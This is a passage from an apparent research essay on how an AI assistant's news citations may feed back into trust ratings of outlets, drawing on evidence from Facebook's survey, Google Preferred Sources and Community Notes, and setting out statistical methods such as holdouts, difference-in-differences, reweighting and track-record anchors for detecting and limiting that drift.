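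When people could see the download counts, the most popular songs got a larger share of the downloads than when the counts were hidden. Success also became less predictable, because a song could do well in one copy of the site and badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, as the songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well. The songs in between could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

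As in a Pólya urn, early luck has lasting effects in these results, but quality limits how far a song can rise or fall. Among news sources, an early lead might likewise matter most for the many outlets of middling quality.

A single vote can have a lasting effect on how other readers rate a comment. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a website where users vote comments on news stories up or down. Of 101,281 new comments over five months, they randomly gave some a single false up-vote or down-vote. The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect, because later users tended to correct them with up-votes.

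The opposite happens when an assistant stops citing a source after a few bad ratings, because then the bad ratings are the ones that last. On the comment site, people could still see the comments with false down-votes and correct them. Whether low ratings get corrected may therefore depend on whether the source stays visible.

Hoq and colleagues showed random numbers of likes, shares and comments beside headlines and found that these made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were. Judging accuracy is a different task from voting for a comment, which may explain why they found no comparable effect. The researchers also suggest that the numbers may have meant little to people outside a familiar platform.

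These experiments apply only indirectly to AI citations, because readers of an AI answer don't see the model's score for an outlet or other people's ratings of it. Herding is more likely if a product displays trust scores, or if a developer shows survey participants the current average before asking for their own rating. A developer can avoid that kind of herding by hiding the average, but this wouldn't remove any effect of the citations people saw before the survey.

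### How strong the link is likely to be

The effects are larger for claims than for outlets when measured on a common scale.

| Evidence | What changed | What people rated | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis cited by Nadarevic and colleagues | Statements repeated | Truth of the statements | About 0.50 |
| Ding and colleagues | One citation added | Trust in an AI answer | 0.16 |
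| Altay and colleagues | Two news accounts followed | Trust in news and journalists | 0.13 |
| Aslett and colleagues | Reliability labels added | Trust in the media and in reliable outlets | Below 0.05, not significant |

This is roughly what one would expect, because a reader may have no opinion about an obscure fact until asked to rate it, but may have known a newspaper for decades. The pattern also suggests that an assistant could considerably influence what people believe while only slightly changing how much they trust its sources.

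The result from Altay and colleagues gives a rough idea of the feedback strength, β. Suppose that following an outlet raises trust in it by 0.13 points, the same as the rise for news in general. Suppose also that one extra point of score leads the assistant to give half of the surveyed readers that much extra exposure. Then β would be 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065, and the stable score would be 1/(1 − 0.065) = 1.07 times the stable signal. An outlet with this β could overtake a rival that gets no feedback only if the rival's signal was less than 7% higher, so the feedback would mainly affect the order of outlets that were already close.

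The figure of one half is made up, and it is probably too high, since few people see one outlet cited as often as they would see posts from an account they follow. The true β could still be higher, because trust in the followed outlets may have risen more than trust in news in general, and two weeks may be too short to show the full effect if opinion changes slowly.

β could also be higher for newcomers, because people tend to distrust outlets they don't know. None of these field experiments exposed people to an outlet that was new to most of them, which is the case where citations might matter most.

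## Records of real systems: where public ratings reach a ranking or a model

Even a small effect of citations on trust can build up if the new ratings feed back into the system that chooses the sources. Companies rarely explain in full how they use people's ratings, but for a few systems the public record shows where at least some of the ratings go.

### Facebook's survey of trust in publishers

The clearest case involves Facebook's news feed, not an AI assistant. On 19 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour news sources its users broadly trusted. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey* printed the whole questionnaire. Its two questions were whether people recognised certain websites and how much they trusted each one, with five possible answers from "entirely" to "not at all".

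Facebook turned to its users partly because experts disagreed. Seetharaman (2018) reported in *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation* that Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, described "a massive amount of disagreement" among media organisations about what makes a publication credible. Zuckerberg also didn't want the company to decide which publications were credible.

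Nobody could volunteer for Facebook's survey. Facebook sampled new people at random every day and adjusted the results to represent the population, according to tweets by Mosseri quoted on the blog of AdvertiseMint, a marketing company. Facebook told Engadget (2018) that a publisher's rating would count only if many different groups agreed on it. Mosseri used "broadly trusted" to mean trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, according to his tweet in Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018). A site with devoted fans of one kind would therefore gain little. But a famous outlet has a better chance than a new one of reaching many kinds of reader. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute saw a risk that Facebook would favour long-established brands, though he told the BBC, in *Facebook's news trust survey comprises just two questions*, that he expected a more nuanced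 outcome because Facebook could combine the answers with its other data.

Facebook discarded trust ratings from people who didn't recognise a source. Pennycook and Rand found that this rule made good and bad outlets harder to tell apart. The rule also changes how exposure affects a rating. Suppose 10% of people know a local weekly and rate it 4.0, and everyone else would give it 1.5. The feed then shows the weekly to another 20% of people, who rate it 3.0. Its average rating falls from 4.0 to about 3.3 under Facebook's rule, but would rise from 1.75 to 2.05 if everyone's ratings counted.

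| Whose ratings count | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| Only those of people who know the weekly | 4.00 | 3.33 |

The same exposure raises the weekly's score under one rule and lowers it under the other, even though the new readers like the weekly twice as much as they would have if they hadn't known it. Under Facebook's rule, extra exposure could keep a small outlet's score down, because casual readers are less enthusiastic than its fans. The feedback strength, β, depends on both how readers react and how a developer counts the ratings.

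Facebook did use the ratings. Five days after the announcement, Mosseri said in another tweet, reproduced by Nieman Lab, that trust was a "big signal" for publishers on which Facebook had data and no signal at all for the others. In May 2018, Zuckerberg told news executives that Facebook was already using the data to boost some publishers and suppress others. Facebook's 2021 Content Distribution Guidelines still listed posts from broadly untrusted news publishers among the content the company showed to fewer people. Facebook doesn't seem to have published the scores or the size of their effect, so outsiders can't tell how they affected any particular newspaper.

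The survey respondents were Facebook users, so many of them had probably rated publishers that the feed had already shown them, and their ratings then influenced the feed. The record lacks evidence that seeing a publisher in the feed changed anyone's trust in it. If it didn't, Facebook was repeatedly measuring opinions that it did not influence.

### Google's Preferred Sources

Google's Preferred Sources feature labels a reader's favourite sites in Google's AI answers, but it originally applied only to Top Stories, the block of news articles in search results. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) announced the feature for the United States and India in August 2025. Readers had selected roughly 90,000 different sources by the time Google expanded it worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*.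 Loew (2026) reported for Google in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that the number had passed 600,000 by August 2026. These totals count every source that at least one person picked, so they don't show whether most readers picked the same few well-known newspapers.

Google tells website owners that when a reader selects their site as a preferred source, its articles become more likely to appear in Top Stories. The effect seems to apply only to that reader. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quality Signals And Preferred Sources* notes that Google's documentation contains no promise of a higher position for anyone else. When asked whether a reader's selection could override Google's usual ranking signals, Google's John Mueller replied that it made no sense to show people spam because of a selection, but that seeing more of their preferred sources does help them.

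The feedback loop can work for that one reader without any retraining. She picks a newspaper, Google shows it to her more often, and she gets to know it better and has less reason to look elsewhere. Millions of separate choices could also concentrate overall exposure on a few outlets if most people pick the same ones, even if Google never combines their picks into a single score.

It is harder to establish whether choosing a preferred source changes an AI answer. *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* (Li, May 2026) reported that the labels in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, appeared only when a chosen site happened to be in the answer. Li also reported that Google was working on making the choice a ranking signal in its AI features.

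In October, Google announced that it would expand a row of article links directly below AI Overviews. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode*, says the row gives priority to a reader's preferred sources. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, uses the weaker word "highlight". If AFP is right, choosing a preferred source can change which links a reader sees below an AI summary, but it may not affect which pages the model reads before writing the summary.

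In November, Google published a document describing how it chooses those pages. It weighs relevance, quality, layout and the diversity of the sources when deciding which links to display. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes steps from the document, none of which mentions readers' picks. But Google also writes there that its AI features are integrated directly with its core ranking systems. If it ever used everyone's picks to rank sites in ordinary search, the picks could affect AI answers without a separate change to the model.

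In December 2026, Google merged Preferred Sources with a similar feature in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, under the name Favorites. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that a reader's choices apply to Top Stories, Discover, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google writes in its updated guide for website owners that chosen sites "can also appear" in the two AI features. This wording still doesn't settle whether choosing a site makes the model more likely to cite it.

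A news subscription may have a more direct effect. In December 2025, Google promised to "prioritize links from your subscribed publications" and show them in a separate row, starting with its Gemini assistant, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preferred Sources Now Global & Adds Spotlighting Subscriptions*. People usually pay for a newspaper because they value it, so a subscription is a rough measure of trust. Again, though, the promise covers links, not the text of the answer.

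### Where readers make their choice

Where a reader picks a source affects what researchers can learn about the loop from that choice. Publishers can put a button on their own pages that lets readers add the publisher to their list. Someone who presses it is already reading the publisher's work and may never have seen an AI system cite it. The number of presses also depends on how hard the publisher promotes the button.

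In October 2026, Google tested a button in AI Mode's list of citations that lets readers add or remove preferred sources (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*). Readers who use it are looking at sources the AI has chosen. If Google treated these picks the same as picks made elsewhere, it couldn't tell a reader's independent opinion from a reaction to its own citations.

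Google's evidence that the feature works has a similar weakness. Google reports that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source, but Search Engine Journal notes that the company didn't explain how it measured this or whether it accounted for what people were looking for. People pick sites they already like, so they would probably click on those sites more often than others even without a label.

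### Ratings that a developer could use

On AI Search Arena, the platform whose data Yang analysed, people vote just after seeing the answers' citations. The platform uses the votes to rank AI models, not news outlets, and has publicly released a large set of conversations and votes. A developer could train a reward model on them, as OpenAI did for WebGPT with its own raters' votes, though that precedent doesn't show that any company has trained a product on the Arena's data. Yang found that votes didn't detectably follow the quality of the outlets, so they would give a developer very little information about sources.

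Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a "perennial sources list" of sources they have repeatedly discussed. They give outlets labels such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", and choose them by weighing arguments about matters like fact-checking and corrections, not by taking a poll. The list guides which sources editors cite in articles. AI models learn from Wikipedia and retrieve its pages, so the editors' judgments probably reach AI answers through the articles.

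A developer could also convert the labels directly into scores, but giving unlisted outlets a zero would wrongly treat them as distrusted. Most are missing only because editors have had no reason to argue about them. The editors also can't be treated as a panel unexposed to AI search, since nothing stops them from using it to find sources or investigate an outlet.

### Community Notes and AI writers

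On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. These ratings decide which notes X shows to everyone. X has published the method, called Community Notes, which at its core predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software estimates all of these numbers from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of their support and the note's own score stays low. X displays a note when its score is high enough, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree with each other. Facebook wanted something similar when it looked for sources trusted by people with different reading habits.

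This method removes partisan enthusiasm but wouldn't remove the influence of an AI system that every group uses. If an assistant made a newspaper more familiar to people on both sides, and familiarity led both sides to rate it higher, the increase would look like genuine agreement and raise the newspaper's own score.

In X's Community Notes, people rate individual notes rather than outlets, but notes usually link to sources, and raters can give the quality of those sources as a reason for their rating. Since 2025, X has also allowed AI systems to write notes. People still do the rating, so they see the sources an AI chose before they judge its note.

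*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train the AI writers, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The model would learn to write notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. If raters favoured notes that link to well-known newspapers, the model would learn to cite them, and later raters would see them more often. That would complete the retraining link, but it would strengthen the loop only if seeing the citations made raters trust the newspapers more.

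Another proposal, a Google patent described by Search Engine Journal, would let people press a "trust button" on sites they trust. Those sites can label other sites as useful on particular topics, and the search engine uses the labels in its ranking. An AI system that raised trust in one outlet could therefore change the ranking of many other sites, including some the reader may never have visited. The patent shows only that Google considered the idea, though the article suggests a small possibility that Preferred Sources works as such a signal.

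### What a developer would have to disclose

None of these records shows an AI product whose next round of training uses people's trust in outlets after they have seen the product's citations. The records don't rule this out either, because the companies that hold the relevant data mostly don't explain what they do with it. Google's picks have a documented use in Top Stories, but Google has not disclosed whether it also uses them in training.

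A useful disclosure can be very short. When Google began testing a switch that lets website owners withdraw from its AI features, it said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it wouldn't use the switch to rank sites elsewhere in Search. A similar statement about Favorites would establish whether one reader's choice affects other readers' results. The statement would have to cover training as well as ranking, since a company could keep readers' choices out of its search rankings and still use them to train a reward model.

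Outsiders would also need to know who the raters were, which ratings the developer discarded, and what the raters had already seen. For Favorites, that means separate figures for picks made on a publisher's page and those made beside an AI answer. A survey would need to record whether each person uses the assistant and, ideally, which outlets it has cited to them.

Facebook explained its questions, its sampling and its exclusion rule, which was enough to show that a loop was possible. To estimate the loop's strength, researchers would also have needed publishers' scores from successive rounds, the dates when Facebook updated them, and their weight in the feed. Companies have a reason to keep the weights secret, because publishers could use them to calculate how much they would gain by campaigning for better ratings. An AI developer could give the scores and weights to independent auditors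 under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the dates of its updates, which outsiders could compare with repeated audits of its model's citations.

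## Detecting rating drift caused by a model's own citations

Even with a full record of scores and update dates, an auditor would still have to work out why a rating rose. Suppose a newspaper's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes from 0.54 to 0.58 in the year after an assistant starts citing it more. The citations may have caused the rise, but so may a good investigation by the newspaper or a scandal at its main rival. The average could also rise without anyone changing their mind. If people who use the assistant rate the newspaper 0.7 and everyone else rates it 0.5, the average rises from 0.54 to 0.58 when assistant users go from 20% to 40% of survey respondents.

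Rating drift here means the part of a change in ratings that the model's own citations caused. A developer can work out the feedback strength, β, from successive versions of the score table only if nothing else changed between them. Without that assumption, researchers need ratings of the same newspaper, made at the same time by similar people who didn't see it cited.

### Withholding citations at random

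A randomised experiment gives the most reliable comparison. Many questions have several sources that support the answer about equally well. A developer could pick half of its users at random and, when they ask such questions, have the assistant cite a source other than the newspaper being studied. After a few months, the developer would ask both halves to rate the newspaper. An investigation or a scandal would affect both halves alike, so any difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the citations.

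Replacing the link is better than deleting it, because readers who get fewer links might trust the assistant less, and this could affect how they rate news outlets. In a large experiment by Aral and colleagues, links raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong. With a replacement, the comparison group sees more of a rival, so the result includes any effect the rival has on the newspaper's rating. For most purposes that is the right comparison, because an assistant that doesn't cite the newspaper will usually cite something else.

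The developer could withhold a different random tenth of the outlets from each reader's citations. Every outlet would then have a comparison group, and no reader would lose many sources. The developer should keep each reader's set of withheld outlets the same, since trust builds up over many answers.

The analysis has to include everyone in each group, even people who never noticed a citation. Comparing only those who noticed the newspaper with everyone else would bring back the original problem, because people who notice a newspaper's name may already like it.

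Randomly changing the source scores would also provide an estimate of β. If adding 0.1 to the newspaper's score for half of the readers raises their later ratings by 0.02, β is 0.2. Running the same test on accurate and careless outlets would show how much of this effect reflects readers' judgment of quality.

### Performative power and the online-search experiment

Researchers have already run a similar experiment on search engines, although it measured clicks instead of trust. Its purpose was to measure performative power, a platform's ability to steer people. Let z₀(q) be the outcome in case q under the current system, and z_a(q) the outcome if the platform took action a instead. Then

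PP = the largest value, over all actions a, of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

If the platform's only alternative is to stop citing a newspaper, and the outcome is each reader's rating of that newspaper, performative power (PP) is the average size of the change in those ratings, whether up or down. An experiment can't observe the same reader's rating both with and without the citations, so it compares group averages, which can hide some of the change. If losing the citations raised half of the ratings by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, the averages would be equal even though PP is 0.1. The platform may also have options that would change ratings more than the one tested. An experiment therefore gives a minimum value for PP.

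Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated such a minimum for Google and Bing. They studied whether a search engine can redirect traffic by rearranging results, a question from a European Commission case that had led to a €2.42 billion fine for Google. For each new search, their browser extension applied a randomly chosen arrangement to the results page before the participant saw it. This took about 40 milliseconds, and in an early trial nobody seemed to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 participants. The researchers kept 45,625 of these clicks, nearly 99% of them from Google.

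When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the usual top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%, a 44% drop. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with shopping boxes, a one-place demotion and the display of adverts and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from clicks would therefore find support for almost any order of the top results, and the researchers describe all of these rankings as close to performatively stable. But the usual top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there. Google's ranking therefore seems to contain some information about relevance, but clicks on the ordinary page aren't enough to separate relevance from the effect of position.

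The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could pick a new arrangement for each search because they assumed that a change to one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next. A test of trust would look for lasting effects, so researchers would have to assign an arrangement to each person instead of each search. They would also have to keep the quality of the answers high. In the Commission's case, an experiment on Bing ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

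Outside researchers could use a browser extension to hide links in AI answers without the company's help. But if the text of an answer names the newspaper, readers would still see the name.

### How many raters a test needs

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to detect a shift of 0.05. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. The number of raters in each group is

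n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.05² = 392,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This is a small survey for a company with millions of users, but the number grows quickly in less favourable conditions.

| Situation | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| Shift of 0.05 in the whole group | about 390 |
| Shift of 0.13 standard deviations, as Altay and colleagues found for news in general | about 930 |
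| Shift of 0.05, with random assignment of communities of 50 | about 780 |
| Shift of 0.05 only among the 10% of readers who look at the source | about 39,000 |

The last figure assumes that readers check the web address for about a tenth of the answers with citations, as people did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. The average shift is then only 0.005, a tenth as large, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many people.

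Asking people to rate the newspaper before the experiment as well as after it can reduce the number of participants needed. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts that number from about 390 to about 200. But an early survey may draw people's attention to the newspaper.

A developer who tests 1,000 outlets separately at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if citations have no effect. Averaging the effect over groups of outlets, such as incumbents and newcomers, would be more reliable. It would also help show whether β differs between the groups, since that difference can put outlets in the wrong order.

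### When raters talk to each other

A reader in the comparison group may hear about the newspaper from a friend who saw it cited. Suppose seeing the citations raises a reader's rating by 0.05, and conversation adds up to 0.04 more, in proportion to the share of her friends who saw them. If the developer assigns individuals at random, about half of everyone's friends see the citations. Ratings then rise by 0.07 in the group that sees them and by 0.02 in the comparison group. The measured difference is 0.05, but citing the newspaper to everyone would raise ratings by 0.09.

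The bias can be worse if conversation affects only the ratings of people who haven't seen the citations. Ratings would then rise by 0.05 among people who saw the citations and by 0.02 among those who didn't, a difference of only 0.03. Detecting that difference would take nearly three times as many raters, and the developer might wrongly conclude that there is no drift.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the causal effect of a result's position is a lower bound on performative power only if people don't influence one another. They add that researchers would have to apply the change in position to the whole population at once to show the full extent of a platform's power.

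Assigning whole communities, such as towns or universities, is a compromise, because most conversations then take place between people in the same group. It requires more raters because neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so fifty of them provide less information than fifty strangers. If 2% of the variation in ratings lies between communities (an intra-group correlation of 0.02), communities of 50 multiply the sample size by

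1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98.

Each group then needs about 780 people from 16 communities. Surveying more people in each community soon stops helping, because with this correlation one community can never provide more information than 50 independent raters. Each group therefore needs at least eight communities, however many residents answer. Some people will have friends in other communities, so the comparison group will still hear a little about the newspaper.

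### Keeping an unexposed panel

A developer who can't or won't withhold citations could recruit an unexposed panel, a group of raters who haven't seen the model's citations of the sources they rate. News about an outlet should reach both the panel and the assistant's users, so the developer tracks the gap between their ratings. These figures are invented:

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
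|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant users | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Unexposed panel | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Half of the rise among users also occurred in the panel and probably came from something other than the citations. The remaining 0.03 is the estimate of drift. The original gap of 0.05 isn't evidence of drift, because people who use AI assistants differ from those who don't, for example by being younger on average. Subtracting one survey from the other removes differences that stay constant, but not ones that change. If the newspaper started a video series that appealed mostly to young people, the gap would widen even if the citations had no effect.

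Unexposed people are also hard to find. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of the Google searches made by 900 people produced an AI Overview. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT could therefore see AI citations every day. Asking people whether they have seen AI citations may not help much, because users may not realise that AI wrote the AI Overviews (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). If the supposedly unexposed panel has seen some of the same citations, the estimate of drift is too low.

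The panel can also change over time. As more members start using assistants, the remaining non-users are increasingly unusual, and repeated surveys can make them familiar with outlets they would otherwise never have heard of. Recruiting new members for each survey avoids this, but detecting a change of 0.05 in the gap then takes about 780 people per group in each survey. Interviewing the same people twice would take only about 235 per group if their first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

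A random holdout group would avoid most of these difficulties. The developer would randomly select a small share of its users, and the assistant would never cite certain outlets to them. Because they were selected at random, these users would resemble the others except that they wouldn't see the assistant's citations of those outlets.

### Natural experiments

When an outside event changes which outlets an assistant cites, researchers can compare ratings before and after. A short outage is unlikely to be useful because, although it could change what people click that day, trust in a newspaper probably doesn't change much that quickly. Licensing deals last longer and may increase an outlet's citations suddenly. However, they also give the outlet money for reporting, attract publicity, and tend to involve publishers that are already prominent.

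Opt-outs are more promising. On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and forbids Google from ranking publishers lower in ordinary search for opting out. A site that opts out should therefore lose its AI citations but keep its place in ordinary results, so researchers can study the two kinds of exposure separately.

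Most of the requirement takes effect on 3 December 2026, six months after publication. Google has until 3 March 2027, nine months after publication, to let publishers opt out individual pages.

The usual method for studying such an event is difference-in-differences. Researchers calculate how much ratings changed for the outlets that opted out and subtract the change for similar outlets that didn't. With invented figures:

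| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that opted out | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Outlets that stayed | 0.58 | 0.59 | +0.01 |

The estimated effect of opting out is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. This is correct only if both groups would have changed equally without the opt-outs. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier surveys.

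Publishers choose whether to opt out, so the two groups may differ. Some told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave. Those that do leave may have the most loyal readers, whose trust depends least on the publisher being cited. Opt-outs can also change the comparison group. If the remaining outlets take over the links the others gave up, and this is why their ratings rose by 0.01, then opting out lowered the others' ratings by only 0.02. Comparing changes in the same outlets' ratings among people who rarely see Google's AI answers would help separate the two effects.

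The requirement applies to answers shown to users in the UK, so researchers could also compare ratings of the same outlet in other countries. This comparison may not remain available, because Google plans to offer its control worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training*. Google first tested the control on a subset of UK media sites, so researchers may be able to compare sites that got it early with those that got it later. Reuters' *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026) reports that Google was adding more links to its AI responses at the same time. If incumbents received most of the new links, even a comparison between outlets could be misleading.

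The number of outlets limits how precise the result can be. If only one newspaper opts out, a survey of 100,000 people can measure its rating very precisely but can't separate the effect of the opt-out from the effects of everything else that happened to the newspaper that month.

A company that owns many local newspapers could solve several of these problems with a randomised experiment. If it had 60 titles, it could opt out 30 at random for a year and survey readers in all 60 towns, without needing Google's cooperation. But other assistants would still cite the newspapers, and Google doesn't have to remove content its models have already learned, so the test would measure the effect of reducing exposure rather than eliminating it.

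The CMA also requires Google to tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often people click on it. Publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA didn't require them. Researchers could still use the combined figures to check how much exposure each outlet lost by opting out.

### Using logs alone

Without an experiment, a panel or an outside event, a developer has only its records of who saw which citations and how they later rated each source. It can find patterns in these records, but usually not their causes. In the study of 900 people's searches, users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Users may have clicked less because the Overview satisfied them, or because Google chooses which searches get an Overview and many of these may be simple questions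 that lead to few clicks anyway. The researchers also collected the results pages on two days in April 2025, after the month of browsing, so some pages may have changed since users saw them.

The same difficulty affects trust ratings. People who often see an island's weekly newspaper cited are probably those who ask about the island, and many of them may have liked the newspaper for years. The logs would look the same whether citations made people like the newspaper or its fans asked the questions that led to the citations. The effect of citations on trust is then not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't reveal it.

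Logs are more useful when the developer knows exactly how the software chose the citations. If the assistant cites only outlets that score above a cut-off, researchers can compare outlets just above it with those just below, which should be almost equally good. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention earlier research that used this approach, called regression discontinuity, to study the position of search adverts. The method measures the effect of citation only for outlets near the cut-off, which excludes most famous incumbents and unknown newcomers.

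The logs must also record the citations themselves, because an outlet's place in ordinary search results isn't a good substitute. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results.

### Reweighting by the probability of exposure

If the developer knows how likely each reader was to see a citation, it can correct for some kinds of reader seeing it more often. It weights each exposed reader by 1/p, where p is that reader's probability of exposure, and each unexposed reader by 1/(1 − p). This resembles the correction for police patrols, but the aim here is to compare exposed readers with unexposed ones.

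Suppose 200 islanders rate the weekly 0.8 and 800 mainlanders rate it 0.4, whether or not they see it cited. Islanders have a 90% chance of seeing a citation and mainlanders a 10% chance.

| | Islanders | Mainlanders | Average rating | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a citation | 180 | 80 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Didn't see one | 20 | 720 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Citations have no effect on trust in this example, but they appear to raise it by 0.27 in the raw averages. After reweighting, the 180 exposed islanders count as 180/0.9 = 200 people and the 80 exposed mainlanders as 80/0.1 = 800, which matches the real population. Reweighting the unexposed group gives the same totals, and the difference in trust disappears.

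The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few people with large weights can dominate it. The 260 exposed readers in this example provide about as much information as 122 with equal weights. The correction also depends on knowing the right probabilities. If islanders who already love the weekly ask about the island more than other islanders do, a single probability of 90% for all of them is wrong, and part of the false effect remains. A developer can be sure of the probabilities only if it chose some citations at random and recorded the probabilities at the time.

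Reweighting doesn't change the ratings themselves, so a developer who wants to know how readers would rate the weekly without the assistant should use the reweighted average of the unexposed group. If the assistant cites an established source to every user, that source has no unexposed group, and the developer would need a holdout group or an outside panel.

For a source that the assistant never shows, p is 0 and the weight 1/p is undefined, so collecting more logs under the same policy wouldn't help. If the assistant showed the source to only one reader in a thousand, each of those readers would count as a thousand people, and one bad experience could badly distort the estimate. The developer can't use ratings from people who know the source from elsewhere to determine how new readers would respond to seeing it cited.

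## Anchoring trust ratings to track records

A developer can use an unexposed panel or a holdout group to measure how far citations have moved a newspaper's rating. It could also make its scores less sensitive to citations by combining the ratings with an anchor, which is evidence about a source that the model's citations affect little or not at all. The most obvious anchor is a source's track record, meaning its past checkable claims, scored for whether they proved right.

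### What an anchor does to the two outlets

Suppose the developer gives weight w to the track record and the rest to readers' ratings:

new score = w × track record + (1 − w) × average rating.

For simplicity, assume that the track record equals the stable signal, s. If the average rating is s + β × current score, as in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the scores settle at

stable score = s / (1 − (1 − w)β).

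The anchor therefore reduces the feedback strength from β to (1 − w)β. In the earlier example, outlet A (signal 0.20, β = 0.6) ended up above the better outlet B (signal 0.30, β = 0.2). With an anchor, the illustrative scores become:

| Weight on the track record | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

The correct order returns when w passes about 0.29, where both outlets score 0.35. That threshold depends on the two values of β, which a developer may not know.

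In this example, a penalty on large scores would work as well as an anchor, because a penalty of δ puts the outlets in the same order as an anchor with w = δ/(1 + δ). The anchor is more useful when readers' opinions were wrong before the model existed. Suppose two outlets have the same track record of 0.30 and the same β of 0.6, but readers mark one down by 0.10 because of the prejudice against poor regions described earlier. Without an anchor, their scores settle in a ratio of 2 to 3, with or without a penalty. Giving half the weight to the track record brings the scores to 0.36 and 0.43, a ratio of 5 to 6.

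### Claims and forecasts with a known outcome

Track records are easiest to compile for claims that events later confirm or contradict. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) traced 501 newspaper rumours of company mergers from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article. They counted a rumour as accurate if someone made a public bid for the company within a year, and a third met this standard.

A newspaper's circulation and age did not significantly predict its accuracy, so a track record of this kind wouldn't simply favour well-known newspapers. But measured accuracy depends heavily on how it is defined. Only 8.4% of rumours would count as accurate if they had to come true within a month and name the right buyer. A truthful report of merger talks also counts as wrong if the talks later collapse.

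A rumour's accuracy depended more on the journalist than on the newspaper's characteristics. Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal* reported 24 rumours, of which 15 were correct. Assuming all 24 appeared in the *Journal*, excluding them would lower its accuracy from 39% to 34%. An outlet's track record can become outdated when a good reporter leaves.

For forecasts that state a probability, a developer can use the Brier score:

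Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

News stories rarely include probabilities. If a developer treated every merger rumour in the *Journal* as a 100% forecast, the newspaper's Brier score would be 0.61. If the *Journal* had given each rumour a 39% chance, its score would have been 0.24. An article's wording gives some indication of the reporters' confidence. Ahern and Sosyura found that rumours were less likely to come true when the article used more words like "maybe" and "perhaps". Counting right and wrong claims ignores this hedging.

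Brier scores are comparable only when outlets forecast the same events. If a newspaper gave each of its rumours a 17% chance and 17% of them came true, it would score 0.14. This is better than 0.24, even though far fewer of its rumours came true, because unlikely events are easier to forecast.

### Corrections and expert ratings

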